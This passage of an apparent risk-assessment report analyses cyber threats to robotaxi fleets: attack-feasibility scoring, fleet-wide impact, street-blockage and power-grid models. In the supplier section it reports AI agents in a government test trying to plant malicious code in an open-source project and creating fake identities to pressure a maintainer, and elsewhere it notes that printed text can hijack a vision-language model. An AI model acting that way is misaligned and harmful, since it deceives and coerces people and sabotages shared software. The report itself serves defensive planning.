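The next step is to identify damage scenarios, which are harmful consequences for road users. In this example, a car fails to brake at speed and hits a pedestrian. A threat scenario is a possible cause of the damage. The two threat scenarios here are an attacker getting altered brake software into one car and an attacker getting it into the whole fleet.

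An attack path is the series of deliberate actions that brings about a threat scenario. A stranger might load altered software into one parked car through a maintenance port that the manufacturer left open. An intruder might break into the operator's network and release altered software to every car. Or someone might buy a spare control unit, extract a secret that all 1,000 cars share, and use it to forge an update.

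The analyst then rates how feasible each path is. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out the standard's example scale, which gives more points to harder attacks:

- Time: 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 17 for six months and 19 for longer.
- Expertise: from 0 for a layperson to 8 for a team of different experts.
- Knowledge of the product: from 0 if it is public to 11 if it is strictly confidential.
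- Window of opportunity: from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.
- Equipment: from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several custom-made ones.

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The analyst rates safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Brake failure at speed, for example, has a severe safety impact. The analyst then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the standard's example matrix, in which severe impact with high feasibility scores 5 and the value falls as either rating falls.

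| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total and feasibility | Risk value | Cars reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open port in a parked car | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13, high | 5 | 1 |
| Break-in to the operator's network | 17 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 27, very low | 2 | 1,000 |
| Shared secret from a spare part | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14, medium | 4 | Up to 1,000 |

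The first and last rows use Breier and Hou's reference values for similar hardware attacks. The break-in scores are assumptions for this example. They represent an expert who needs up to six months, some restricted information and ordinary equipment. The last row covers only extracting the secret, so delivering the forged update could add points.

When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility among them. The fleet-wide scenario therefore gets a risk value of 4 and the one-car scenario gets 5, so an analyst using these values would deal with the attack on one car before the attack on a thousand.

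In the last step, treatment, the operator chooses whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It has to record its reasons if it shares a risk or retains one on the basis of assumptions. It could close the maintenance port. It could also switch to digital signatures, which let a car check an update with a public key that cannot be used to forge one. This switch would remove the shared secret, leave the break-in as the only rated path to the whole fleet, and reduce the fleet's risk value from 4 to 2.

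A low value also saves the developer work, because ISO/SAE allows a company to omit the standard's requirements for product development and validation for threat scenarios with a risk value of 1. In the example matrix, very low feasibility gives that value even when the impact is major. A company under pressure to finish a car therefore has a reason to prefer the lower rating.

It also has some freedom to choose how it gets there, because the standard includes two other example methods. One looks only at where the attacker has to be, and rates any attack over a network as high and any physical attack as very low. This reverses the ranking in the table: the break-in gets 5 and the other two paths get 2. The other borrows from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws, and multiplies four factors:

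E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

The exploitability score is E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U, where V is the attacker's position, C the complexity of the attack, P the privileges it needs and U whether a user has to do something. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Scores up to 1.05 count as very low, so every physical attack gets that rating. Breier and Hou show that the method therefore cannot distinguish an open port from a well-protected chip. An official learns very little from a risk value without knowing the method behind it.

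*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies the analysis to energy storage, avoids the problem by leaving feasibility unrated. All 37 of its threats need treatment based on their impact alone. This is cautious when nobody knows how hard an attack would be, but it makes the judgement depend entirely on the impact rating.

### One car or a thousand

The impact rating cannot fully reflect the scale of an attack on a fleet. ISO/SAE defines a damage scenario by its effect on "a road user", such as a passenger, pedestrian or vehicle owner. Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, note that the analysis takes the viewpoint of affected road users and that the number of vehicles is an overlooked part of the risk. A fatal brake failure is rated severe whether it happens in one car or a thousand, because the scale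 has no higher level.

This also affects how risks are treated. Suppose the operator releases every update to ten cars first and waits a day before sending it to the rest. If it notices the altered software in time, the attack affects ten cars instead of 1,000. Releasing updates in stages is one of the best protections a fleet can have, but it doesn't lower the risk value, because the attack is no harder to carry out and would harm a person in front of one of those ten cars just as badly.

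The standard leaves out other things that matter to a fleet. It covers one vehicle function at a time and excludes back-end servers, though a company may choose to consider them. The harm that blocked streets cause to someone at home waiting for an ambulance could also be left out, because that person is not obviously a road user. Companies may add their own impact categories, but an official has to check whether they did.

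EVITA, an older European method, partly accounts for the number of vehicles involved. On its five-point safety scale, as reproduced by Abouelnaga and Jakobs, life-threatening or fatal injuries score 3 for one vehicle and 4 for more than one, whether that is two or two thousand.

Fowler and Maple suggest a separate impact factor based on the number of vehicles. Using UK registrations, they rate a population of at least a million as severe and anything below 25,000 as negligible. These thresholds may suit a carmaker comparing popular models with rare ones, but they work badly for robotaxis. The 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco's blackout would count as negligible, as would a fleet of 20,000. The damage came from the cars' concentration in one city, which a national count cannot measure.

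In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues simulate how an attack affects surrounding traffic. They compare speeds and flows with and without the attack and count collisions by severity instead of choosing one overall rating. They intend the results to support the standard's impact step, which currently depends heavily on the assessor's expertise.

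PAS 11281 covers a wider system that includes cars, farm and mining vehicles, roadside equipment, communication links, repair shops and digital services. It also covers systemic risks, such as a weakness in one update server, which look small until an analyst considers how the parts depend on one another. Its definition of an accident includes damage to the environment, so a hacked sprayer that poisons a stream counts even if no road user is nearby. But its provisions are only recommendations, and BSI warns users to take care that claims of compliance do not mislead.

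An operator can combine the two documents without a new formula by keeping the ISO/SAE value for the individual car and recording next to it how many vehicles the attack reaches, how close together they operate, and how soon someone would notice the attack.

### Points of entry

An attacker's route into a fleet largely determines how many vehicles one success affects.

| Point of entry | What an attacker might try | What one success reaches |
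|---|---|---|
| Update and fleet servers | Release altered software or order cars to stop | Every connected car, unless the operator releases in stages |
| Remote assistance | Send false advice or overload the agents | One car per piece of advice; every car that needs help if the agents are overloaded |
| Sensors and satellite positioning | Create false echoes, blind a sensor or give a false position | Vehicles within range |
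| Learned perception | Place an object or image that the software misreads | Vehicles that pass it, though the same trick may work on every car with that software |
| Language models that interpret the scene | Display text that the model takes as a command | Vehicles that read it, with the same risk of repetition |
| Suppliers | Insert a flaw into a shared part or program | Potentially every fleet that uses it |

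Most known incidents could have reached more than one vehicle. Fowler and Maple collected 27 incidents from a 25-year period, judged how far each could spread, and found that only five were limited to a single vehicle or component. The share of all attacks that could reach more than one vehicle is probably lower, because researchers and journalists have more reason to publish a method that works on many cars.

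In the best-known case, from 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely entered a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system and gained control of its brakes and acceleration. They demonstrated the attack on one car, but it led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, so the demonstration alone would have been a poor measure of the risk.

People without much technical skill have also gained this kind of reach through fleet servers. In 2010, according to Fowler and Maple, a former employee was able to disable multiple vehicles remotely or sound their horns. In 2019, cracked fleet-management apps gave access to thousands of accounts and might have let someone immobilise thousands of vehicles.

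Attacks on sensors need no password. Jayaratne and colleagues describe how lasers can distort what a vehicle's sensors detect, causing it to brake unnecessarily, change lanes or stop detecting its surroundings. Projected images have also made vehicles react to things that were not there. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, describe an attacker who delays the messages that keep machines' clocks synchronised. The messages are unaltered, so checking them for tampering does not reveal the attack. Hamad and Steinhorst recommend that vehicles test whether outside information is plausible before relying on it.

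Learned perception creates another problem because the cars share a model. Breier and Hou note that attackers can sometimes recover a model's parameters by measuring physical signals such as a chip's power use. An attacker with a spare unit could then search, without going near the fleet, for images that fool the model.

A model that processes both images and language may read words on a sign or a shirt, and it may not reliably distinguish them from its operator's instructions. Someone could exploit this with a printed sentence, without access to the operator's network. A sensible defence is to let the language model suggest an action while separate software limits what the vehicle may do. Similarly, Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice from a remote agent.

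Suppliers are harder for the operator to watch. The ISO/SAE standard allows companies to use ready-made components, including open-source software, whose makers may never have followed it. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reported that AI agents in a British government test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the person who approves changes. Similar projects supply code to many industries, although this one was not a vehicle component.

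An attack can sometimes spread through a whole fleet without a central server. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the Bluetooth set-up feature of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared built-in keys, so a method that worked on one worked on others. An infected robot could search for more robots within radio range and infect them in turn. The researchers showed that this spread was possible but did not report an actual outbreak. Disconnecting a central server may therefore not stop an attack once machines can infect their neighbours.

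### Why feasibility ratings expire

The first person to carry out an attack often has to find the weakness and a way to exploit it, while later attackers can follow published instructions. Breier and Hou apply this to an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip accept software it should reject. The first attacker may need up to six months, which gives a total of 27 and a very low feasibility rating. A later attacker with the published method and a spare unit may need a week, and the total falls to 11, which gives a high rating. If the impact is severe, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 even though the car is unchanged.

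The scale exaggerates some of these movements. Going from one month to six adds 13 points, enough to turn a medium rating into a very low one. EVITA gives six months 10 points where ISO/SAE gives 17, and neither figure comes from a count of real attacks. With EVITA's figure, the imaginary break-in would total 20, and its risk value would be 3 instead of 2.

Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so followers have plenty of time. Breier and Hou therefore propose rating hardware attacks for a follower unless evidence shows that each unit requires fresh work. They would also give no credit for a chip's resistance until the developer has the required evidence, because a very low rating implies strong protection and a description of the design does not prove it. Their review of ten published attacks on car components supports this caution, since strong encryption is little help if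 the manufacturer leaves another way in. Seven of the attacks used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update feature, while only four attacked a cryptographic calculation.

Ratings also depend on conditions that a design-stage analysis may overlook. Hamad and Steinhorst observe that false satellite positions are much more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) notes that two attacks with the same rating can also differ greatly in how often the car's monitoring detects them. This difference could be decisive for a fleet, because a staged release protects the remaining cars only if somebody notices trouble in the first ones.

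### What AI systems can do for an attacker

AI could reduce the time and expertise that an attack needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests this by giving AI models a goal inside a simulated network, called a cyber range. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company network. The model has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the models had standard hacking tools and could use up to 100 million tokens per run. Tokens are the small units of text that a model processes.

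A second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to machines because it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed it, but that was out of date by May 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

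AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year, and the newest models were already ahead of the trend. An operator that reviews its feasibility ratings once a year could be relying on a very outdated estimate of what attackers can do.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called "Zero Energy". It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research network in every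 completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the same model. That figure may be for a single fast run, but neither article explains the difference.

Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No human or AI team was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve them.

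According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence authority, cautioned that the test results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it added that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

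There is less evidence about real industrial systems. Frenos, a company that sells protection against attacks on such systems, tested whether ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems, but not whether they could carry them out. Three commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that some plans omitted essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. The article also describes a real attack on a Mexican water utility in January, in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude to identify monitoring interfaces but failed to reach the operational controls.

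A defended robotaxi fleet differs from all of these tests. Zero Energy had no vehicles, no update-signing equipment and no staff who might notice a strange release. Its models finished once they controlled a group of Windows computers, but a fleet intruder would still have to get altered software approved, signed and accepted by the cars. Fleet operators also have office networks, so the results are most relevant to the first part of the imaginary break-in.

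The table's scores show how much that first part matters. If AI reduced the whole attack from six months to one, the total would fall from 27 to 14 and the risk value would rise from 2 to 4. If the attack took a day, the total would be 10 and the risk value 5, even if the attacker still had to be an expert. No published test justifies assuming one day for the whole attack, but six months is no longer a safe assumption, at least for the part that runs through the office network.

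Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI had them search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. A fleet operator could do this before every major release. An official should still assume that an intruder may get into the office network, and ask the operator to show what would stop one stolen account from sending software to a thousand cars.

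## Estimating how disruption spreads through a city and its infrastructure

Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis is stalled 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year, independently of the others. On average, one car is stalled at any moment. Other drivers can usually get round it, and one tow truck can deal with it. The chance that ten or more cars are stalled at a given moment is roughly one in nine million.

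If the cars also share a failure, such as a two-hour server outage once a year, each car's stalled time rises only from 0.1% to about 0.12%. An operator that promised 99.9% availability would miss its target by about 0.02 percentage points. But all 1,000 cars would be stalled at once for those two hours. The outage accounts for nearly all of the danger to the city, even though it makes up less than a fifth of the fleet's stalled time over the year.

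Averages therefore reveal little about the event that matters most, a shared outage. The average number of stalled cars rises from 1.0 to 1.2, a change too small to notice, while the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the number varies, jumps from 1 to 15. An official learns more from the largest number of cars stalled at once in one district and how long they were stalled. A trial with no shared outages is also weak reassurance, because if such outages happen at random about once a year, there is a 61% chance that none will occur during a six-month trial.

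### When stopped cars close a road

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates how a mass stoppage would affect traffic by simulating an attack that disables many cars at once. It does not model how the attacker gains access. The simulated drivers follow the car ahead at a safe distance and change lanes when this lets them and their neighbours drive closer to their preferred speeds. After 100 seconds of normal traffic on a three-lane road, the researchers stopped a random selection of cars and checked whether the rest could get past.

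The simulations covered traffic from nearly empty to bumper to bumper, and the share of disabled cars ranged from none to all. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs. In nearly all the others, it kept moving at roughly 400 vehicles per hour per lane. The outcome depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre of lane, and hardly at all on how busy the road was.

The researchers explain this by percolation, a physics term for the sudden appearance of a connected path, or in this case a connected barrier, across a system. Three disabled cars nearly side by side block a three-lane road even when traffic is light. Clogging, the more familiar kind of jam, builds up gradually as traffic arrives at a bottleneck.

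A barrier of this kind is a matter of geometry, so a formula can replace the simulation. A car in dense traffic takes up about 7 m, and a driver can slip between two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes only if their centres are at least 14 m apart. Call this distance *s*. If the cars stand at random positions on a road of length *L*, the probability that a given pair is too close together is

q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

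On a road with *ℓ* lanes, a barrier needs one car from each lane, with every neighbouring pair too close. This has probability q^(ℓ−1). If each lane holds *n* disabled cars, there are n^ℓ ways to pick one from each lane, and the probability that at least one of these combinations closes the road is

P = 1 − [1 − q^(ℓ−1)]^(n^ℓ)

On a 1 km road with six disabled cars in each lane, q is 0.0278. Two lanes give 36 pairs of cars, so P = 1 − (1 − 0.0278)^36, or about 0.64. Three lanes give 216 combinations, but each closes the road with a probability of 0.00077, so P falls to about 0.15 even though the road now holds 18 disabled cars instead of 12.

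| Disabled cars per km per lane | 1 km road, two lanes | 1 km road, three lanes | 100 m block, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 13 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The formula treats the combinations as independent although many of them share cars, so it is only an approximation. It still accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the simulated results. Vivek and colleagues then took the recorded positions of real vehicles from a US Department of Transportation dataset, froze a random selection of them, and found an equally close match. This is good evidence that the formula still works when cars are spaced as real drivers space them. It is little evidence about which cars would stop in a real attack, because the researchers again chose the stopped cars at random.

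For Manhattan, researchers calculated each street's probability of closure, closed streets at random according to those probabilities, and counted the junctions that drivers could still reach from one another. Below about ten disabled cars per kilometre per lane, only small pieces of the network break off. At about 13, the largest connected piece is no longer much bigger than the second largest, and the city has fragmented. At 20, almost every street is closed. A street grid can stay largely connected through many random closures and then fragment abruptly. Mathematicians have proved that on an infinite square grid, the connected network disappears when half of the streets are closed at random.

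Thirteen cars per kilometre per lane is about 10% of what Manhattan's streets can hold, or 30% of the cars in moderate traffic. The four largest carmakers in New York State each accounted for around 10% of registered vehicles. Vivek and colleagues estimate that disabling one maker's cars in the rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of fragmenting the city, and disabling two makers' cars a more than 95% chance. Access to hospitals and fire stations falls sharply at the point where the city fragments.

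With about 2,500 disabled cars or fewer, over 95% of Manhattan's streets stay open, but chance can still cause severe local disruption. In one run, 2,500 cars spread at random over the island closed more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

### Why far fewer cars were enough in San Francisco

By the Manhattan figures, San Francisco's robotaxis should have caused very little disruption in the blackout of December 2025. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800 vehicles, a third of the number that leaves Manhattan almost entirely open. These cars also did not all stop at once. The 1,593 stops recorded over 11 hours can be used to estimate roughly how many did. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, estimates that a robotaxi incident takes about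 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. If every stop had lasted that long, an average of 48 cars would have been stopped at any moment. The number at the evening peak was certainly higher, but probably in the low hundreds at most.

The mismatch is most likely due to where the cars stopped. The formula assumes the cars are spread evenly along the road, but the real ones had a reason to stop at junctions, where the signals were dark. Futurism's *Waymo Problems* describes a video of at least five Waymos in one junction. According to the documents that GSMinfo summarises, six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square.

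If five robotaxis wait at the line on the same two-lane approach to a dark junction, each equally likely to be in either lane, the probability that they occupy both lanes and so close the approach is 94%. If the same five cars are spread at random along a kilometre of the same road, the formula gives 16%. A car that stops inside the junction may also block the cross street, which the formula does not count.

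Vivek and colleagues considered junctions and concluded that they could leave them out. They calculated that adding a 20 m junction to a 1 km road raises the probability of a blockage by only 0.0002, or one or two of Manhattan's roughly 10,000 junctions. However, they used a density of 15 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, at which the two-lane road is already 99.8% certain to be blocked, so an extra 20 m could hardly make a difference. At six cars per kilometre per lane, the same calculation gives an increase of 0.007, or about 70 junctions, and it still assumes that a car is no more likely to stop at a junction than anywhere else.

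The formula can also overestimate the probability. For a single-lane road, it gives a probability of 1 as soon as the density rises above zero, even if the expected number of disabled cars on that road is only 0.1. It also doesn't account for drivers who cross into the oncoming lane.

The clustering explanation for San Francisco is an inference from videos and city documents. Testing it would require the position and duration of every stop, and Waymo has not published the durations. Waymo offers a competing explanation, attributing the citywide gridlock mainly to the number of dark traffic lights, which would have slowed traffic even without robotaxis. The two causes probably reinforced each other, as slow traffic leaves less room to get round a stopped car. Vivek and colleagues similarly found, when they simulated a Manhattan-like grid over time, that traffic clogged at densities well below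 the threshold for fragmentation.

A second San Francisco case makes clustering more plausible. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park, stranded dozens of Waymos, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. This time the cars had gathered because their passengers were all in the same area, and the average density across the city would have looked harmless all evening.

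For a robotaxi fleet, the Manhattan threshold is best read as the point beyond which a city certainly stops working. It is not evidence that smaller numbers of stopped cars are safe. An analyst can get a more useful estimate by placing the cars where each failure would leave them: at dark traffic signals in a blackout, outside a stadium after a match, or at random if a server stops every car at once.

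### Splitting the fleet, and what it costs

Vivek and colleagues propose dividing connected vehicles among separate networks so that one intrusion reaches only some of them. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of a city's connected vehicles, they estimate that the chance of citywide fragmentation is below 10% if an attacker breaks into one. To stop the whole city, an attacker would need to break into many networks at once.

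To limit how many cars it could lose in one break-in, a robotaxi operator would need separate update servers, signing keys and log-ins for each part of its fleet. It would then have more networks that could fail. If each network has an independent 1% chance of a break-in every year, a fleet of 1,000 cars on one network has a 1% chance of losing them all, while the same fleet split evenly across 20 networks has an 18% chance of losing at least 50. The average number of cars lost per year is the same, but failures are smaller and more frequent. This is usually better for the city, though it gives the company more incidents to explain.

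Splitting the remote agents as well would make ordinary service worse. Suppose requests arrive at random, take an average of 30 seconds each, and keep 70 agents busy 80% of the time. Under the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, about 5% of requests wait for a free agent. If the company divides the same agents and work into ten pools of seven, about 49% wait, and the average wait across all requests rises from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. A common pool handles small surges better, but a large surge can delay help for every car. An operator could reserve small pools for emergencies and share the rest.

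Cummings proposed a different kind of reserve in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), calling on the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. A backup centre would help if the main one lost its connection, but it would have helped less in the blackout unless it also had enough people to answer the surge.

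Splitting a fleet into separate networks gives less protection if the networks share causes of failure. Twenty networks that run identical software share any flaw in it, and an intruder who has broken into one can try the same method on the other 19. Using different software for each would remove that weakness, but the company would have to write, test and repair 20 versions, and would probably test each less well. Machines that can infect their neighbours by radio, like the Unitree robots described earlier, could also carry an attack from one network to another. Dividing the servers doesn't protect the fleet from a citywide power cut either.

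If each network serves one district, a single break-in stops every robotaxi there, but if the operator mixes the networks across the city, it stops one car in twenty everywhere. Mixing is better for keeping streets open, though it makes the disabled cars harder for crews to find and collect. Even then, 50 stopped cars could block ten junctions, with five at each. Separate networks don't prevent cars from clustering like this, so a limit on how many robotaxis may gather in one place adds protection. GSMinfo reports a similar measure in San Francisco, where the mayor's office now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

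### Hijacked demand on the power grid

Electricity companies also depend on millions of households switching their appliances on and off independently, which makes total demand predictable. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) asked what would happen if an attacker took over many internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switched them all on or off at once.

In North America, alternating current runs at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz). When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, relays disconnect the generators to protect them from damage, which makes the shortage worse. How fast the frequency falls depends on inertia, the energy stored in the heavy spinning parts of the generators.

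Soltan and colleagues first tested a standard model with nine connection points and 315 MW of demand. Raising demand by about 30% at the points that serve customers disconnected all the generators within ten seconds. The attacker would need to control about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. In a much larger model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, raising demand by only 1% overloaded some lines. As the power shifted to other lines, those overloaded too, until 263 had failed and 86% of demand had lost supply. That attack would take about 210,000 air conditioners.

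A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that the earlier study left out most of what protects a real grid. Grid operators must be able to keep the grid running after losing any single generator or line, a requirement known as N-1. In Texas this means keeping at least 2,700 MW in reserve, while 1% of peak demand is about 700 MW. The paper concludes that a grid that collapses after a 1% rise in demand probably did not meet the requirement. The earlier study also removed each overloaded line immediately, whereas a real line heats up and sags, and its relay waits before disconnecting it, for a time that depends on how severe the overload is.

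Under-frequency load shedding made more difference than any other protection. It automatically disconnects blocks of customers, though never hospitals, when the frequency falls too low. Huang and colleagues showed its effect on the same nine-point model by raising demand by 15%. Without load shedding, every generator disconnected and the whole system lost power. With it, relays cut 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz and a total of 15% at 58.9 Hz, the frequency recovered, and every generator stayed connected. The researchers then simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points.

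| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | About 822,000 | Frequency dips to 59.875 Hz; no protection has to act |
| 10% rise | Over 8 million | Relays cut 5% of demand; no further lines overload |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Relays cut 25% of demand; regions drift apart in frequency |
| 30% fall | About 24 million, all running | Relays disconnect 25% of generation; frequency settles near 60 Hz |

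The reply is convincing about the 1% attack. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated the N-1 objection and correctly argued that extra demand all over the grid loads the lines differently from the loss of one generator. But a 1% rise in demand, spread evenly, is unlikely to push many lines over their limits.

The answer is less clear for an attack on one region. Huang and colleagues spread the hijacked devices evenly over the grid and left concentrated attacks to future work. Soltan and colleagues describe one deliberately concentrated attack, which raises demand at one end of a major line between two regions and lowers it at the other, so that the line overloads while total demand hardly changes. The traffic research has a similar weakness, because its model becomes much too optimistic when failures are concentrated in one place.

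A "no blackout" result can also include widespread loss of power. In the 10% attack, the grid stays up because relays disconnect about 4,100 MW of customers. At an assumed 2 kW each, that is about two million households, over 15 times the number of customers who lost power in San Francisco. The relays don't disconnect hospitals, but if they cut power to traffic signals, they would create the conditions that stalled the robotaxis.

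An attacker needs fewer of the newer devices to reach the same total power. The 10% attack takes over eight million air conditioners at 1 kW each, but only about 1.2 million home car chargers at 7 kW, or 55,000 fast chargers at 150 kW. Batteries that can also feed the grid are even more useful to an attacker, because switching a 100 kW unit from charging to discharging changes the balance of supply and demand by 200 kW. An attacker who controls inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can disrupt supply as well as demand. Inverters also tend to replace the heavy generators that give a grid inertia, and Soltan and colleagues found that some attacks which a high-inertia grid withstood were dangerous when inertia was low.

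Researchers have studied the security of these devices. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) cites known weaknesses in solar inverters and car chargers. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (2023) adds attacks on large fleets of electric vehicles, and notes that most earlier security research focused on electricity companies' own control systems. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2024, revised April 2025), by Maleki, Pan and colleagues, also covers the effects on local distribution networks and electricity markets. The 2026 threat analysis of energy storage described earlier extends this work to batteries.

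A robotaxi operator's own chargers are a modest part of this problem. If a company had 2,000 chargers of 100 kW each in Texas and an intruder switched them all on together, demand would rise by 200 MW, which is less than a tenth of the state's reserve. The danger is greater close to the depot. Local distribution networks mostly have no spare routes and do not have to meet the N-1 standard, which requires a network to keep working after losing any one component. A sudden change in demand could therefore cut power to the surrounding streets well before it affected the wider grid.

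Grid operators can prepare for such attacks. In *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor developed two algorithms that choose generator settings so that no line would overload immediately after an attack. They also devised a way to check beforehand whether operators could clear a temporary overload in time. These safer settings will often cost more than the cheapest ones, so someone has to decide how large an attack is worth paying to withstand.

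### Cascades between networks

The models so far include cars failing on streets and appliances straining the grid, but not failures that spread from one network to another and back. This can happen in real networks because they depend on each other. Phone masts need electricity, and electricity companies control their equipment over phone and data links. Robotaxis need both electricity and data links, and can delay repairs to either by blocking the streets.

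These loops are dangerous because a small increase in dependence between networks can double the damage. Suppose ten neighbourhoods lose power, and each one blacks out, on average, half of another by cutting the communications that its equipment needs. The ten lead to five more, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. If the average is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the total is 50, and at 0.9 it is 100. At 1 or above, the cascade ends only when there are no neighbourhoods left to lose power. Two networks that each look robust when assessed separately may therefore be fragile when they depend on each other.

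Backup power helps because it lowers that average. A four-hour battery at a phone mast stops the failure from spreading through that mast if electricity returns within four hours, and otherwise only delays it. In a longer outage, many masts with the same battery would fail at about the same time, so their identical battery life is another shared cause of failure.

The San Francisco blackout came close to forming such a loop when firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo. The delay was short, and the public record doesn't show whether the power cut had stalled that car. After an earthquake, when crews are needed at dozens of sites, each blocked road could prolong an outage that is stalling more cars.

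Few models join two networks in this way. *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) models both how an attacker's control spreads through household devices and how that affects the grid, so an analyst can treat software patches and new passwords as ways of protecting the electricity supply. An equivalent model for robotaxis would need to include the phone network, the traffic signals and the agents' queue, and someone would have to measure how strongly each depends on the others. Companies and agencies hold these figures separately, and often confidentially.

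### What drivers and repair crews change

All of these estimates describe the first moments of a disruption better than the hours that follow. Huang and colleagues' simulations cover about 30 seconds and don't include the full recovery, which is left to the grid's operators. In Vivek and colleagues' model of a city, disabled cars are never removed from the road.

People start adapting almost at once. Fortune described drivers in San Francisco swerving around Waymos that had stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo says that police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and that the city advised residents to stay at home, which reduced the number of cars trying to get through. The percolation formula includes none of this, so it may overstate how long a road stays closed. But adaptation can also spread the disruption, for example when drivers leave a blocked street and fill the parallel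 one that ambulances were using.

Repair is easier to estimate. If ten crews each need 20 minutes per car, they can clear the 63 cars that needed manual retrieval in San Francisco in a little over two hours, but 500 cars would take them almost 17 hours. Fifty crews could clear 500 cars in just over three hours, but a company that staffs for ordinary days will not have fifty. The order of retrieval also matters, because moving one car out of a junction may free four streets. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city's March 2026 hearing that it had created a triage system to prioritize operational problems.

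These times assume that the crews can reach the cars. If congestion stretches each job to an hour, the ten crews need 50 hours for 500 cars instead of 17. Repairs therefore slow down most when the disruption is worst, and a recovery plan tested with a few stalled cars on open roads will look far better than it is.

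## Assessing harm to ecosystems

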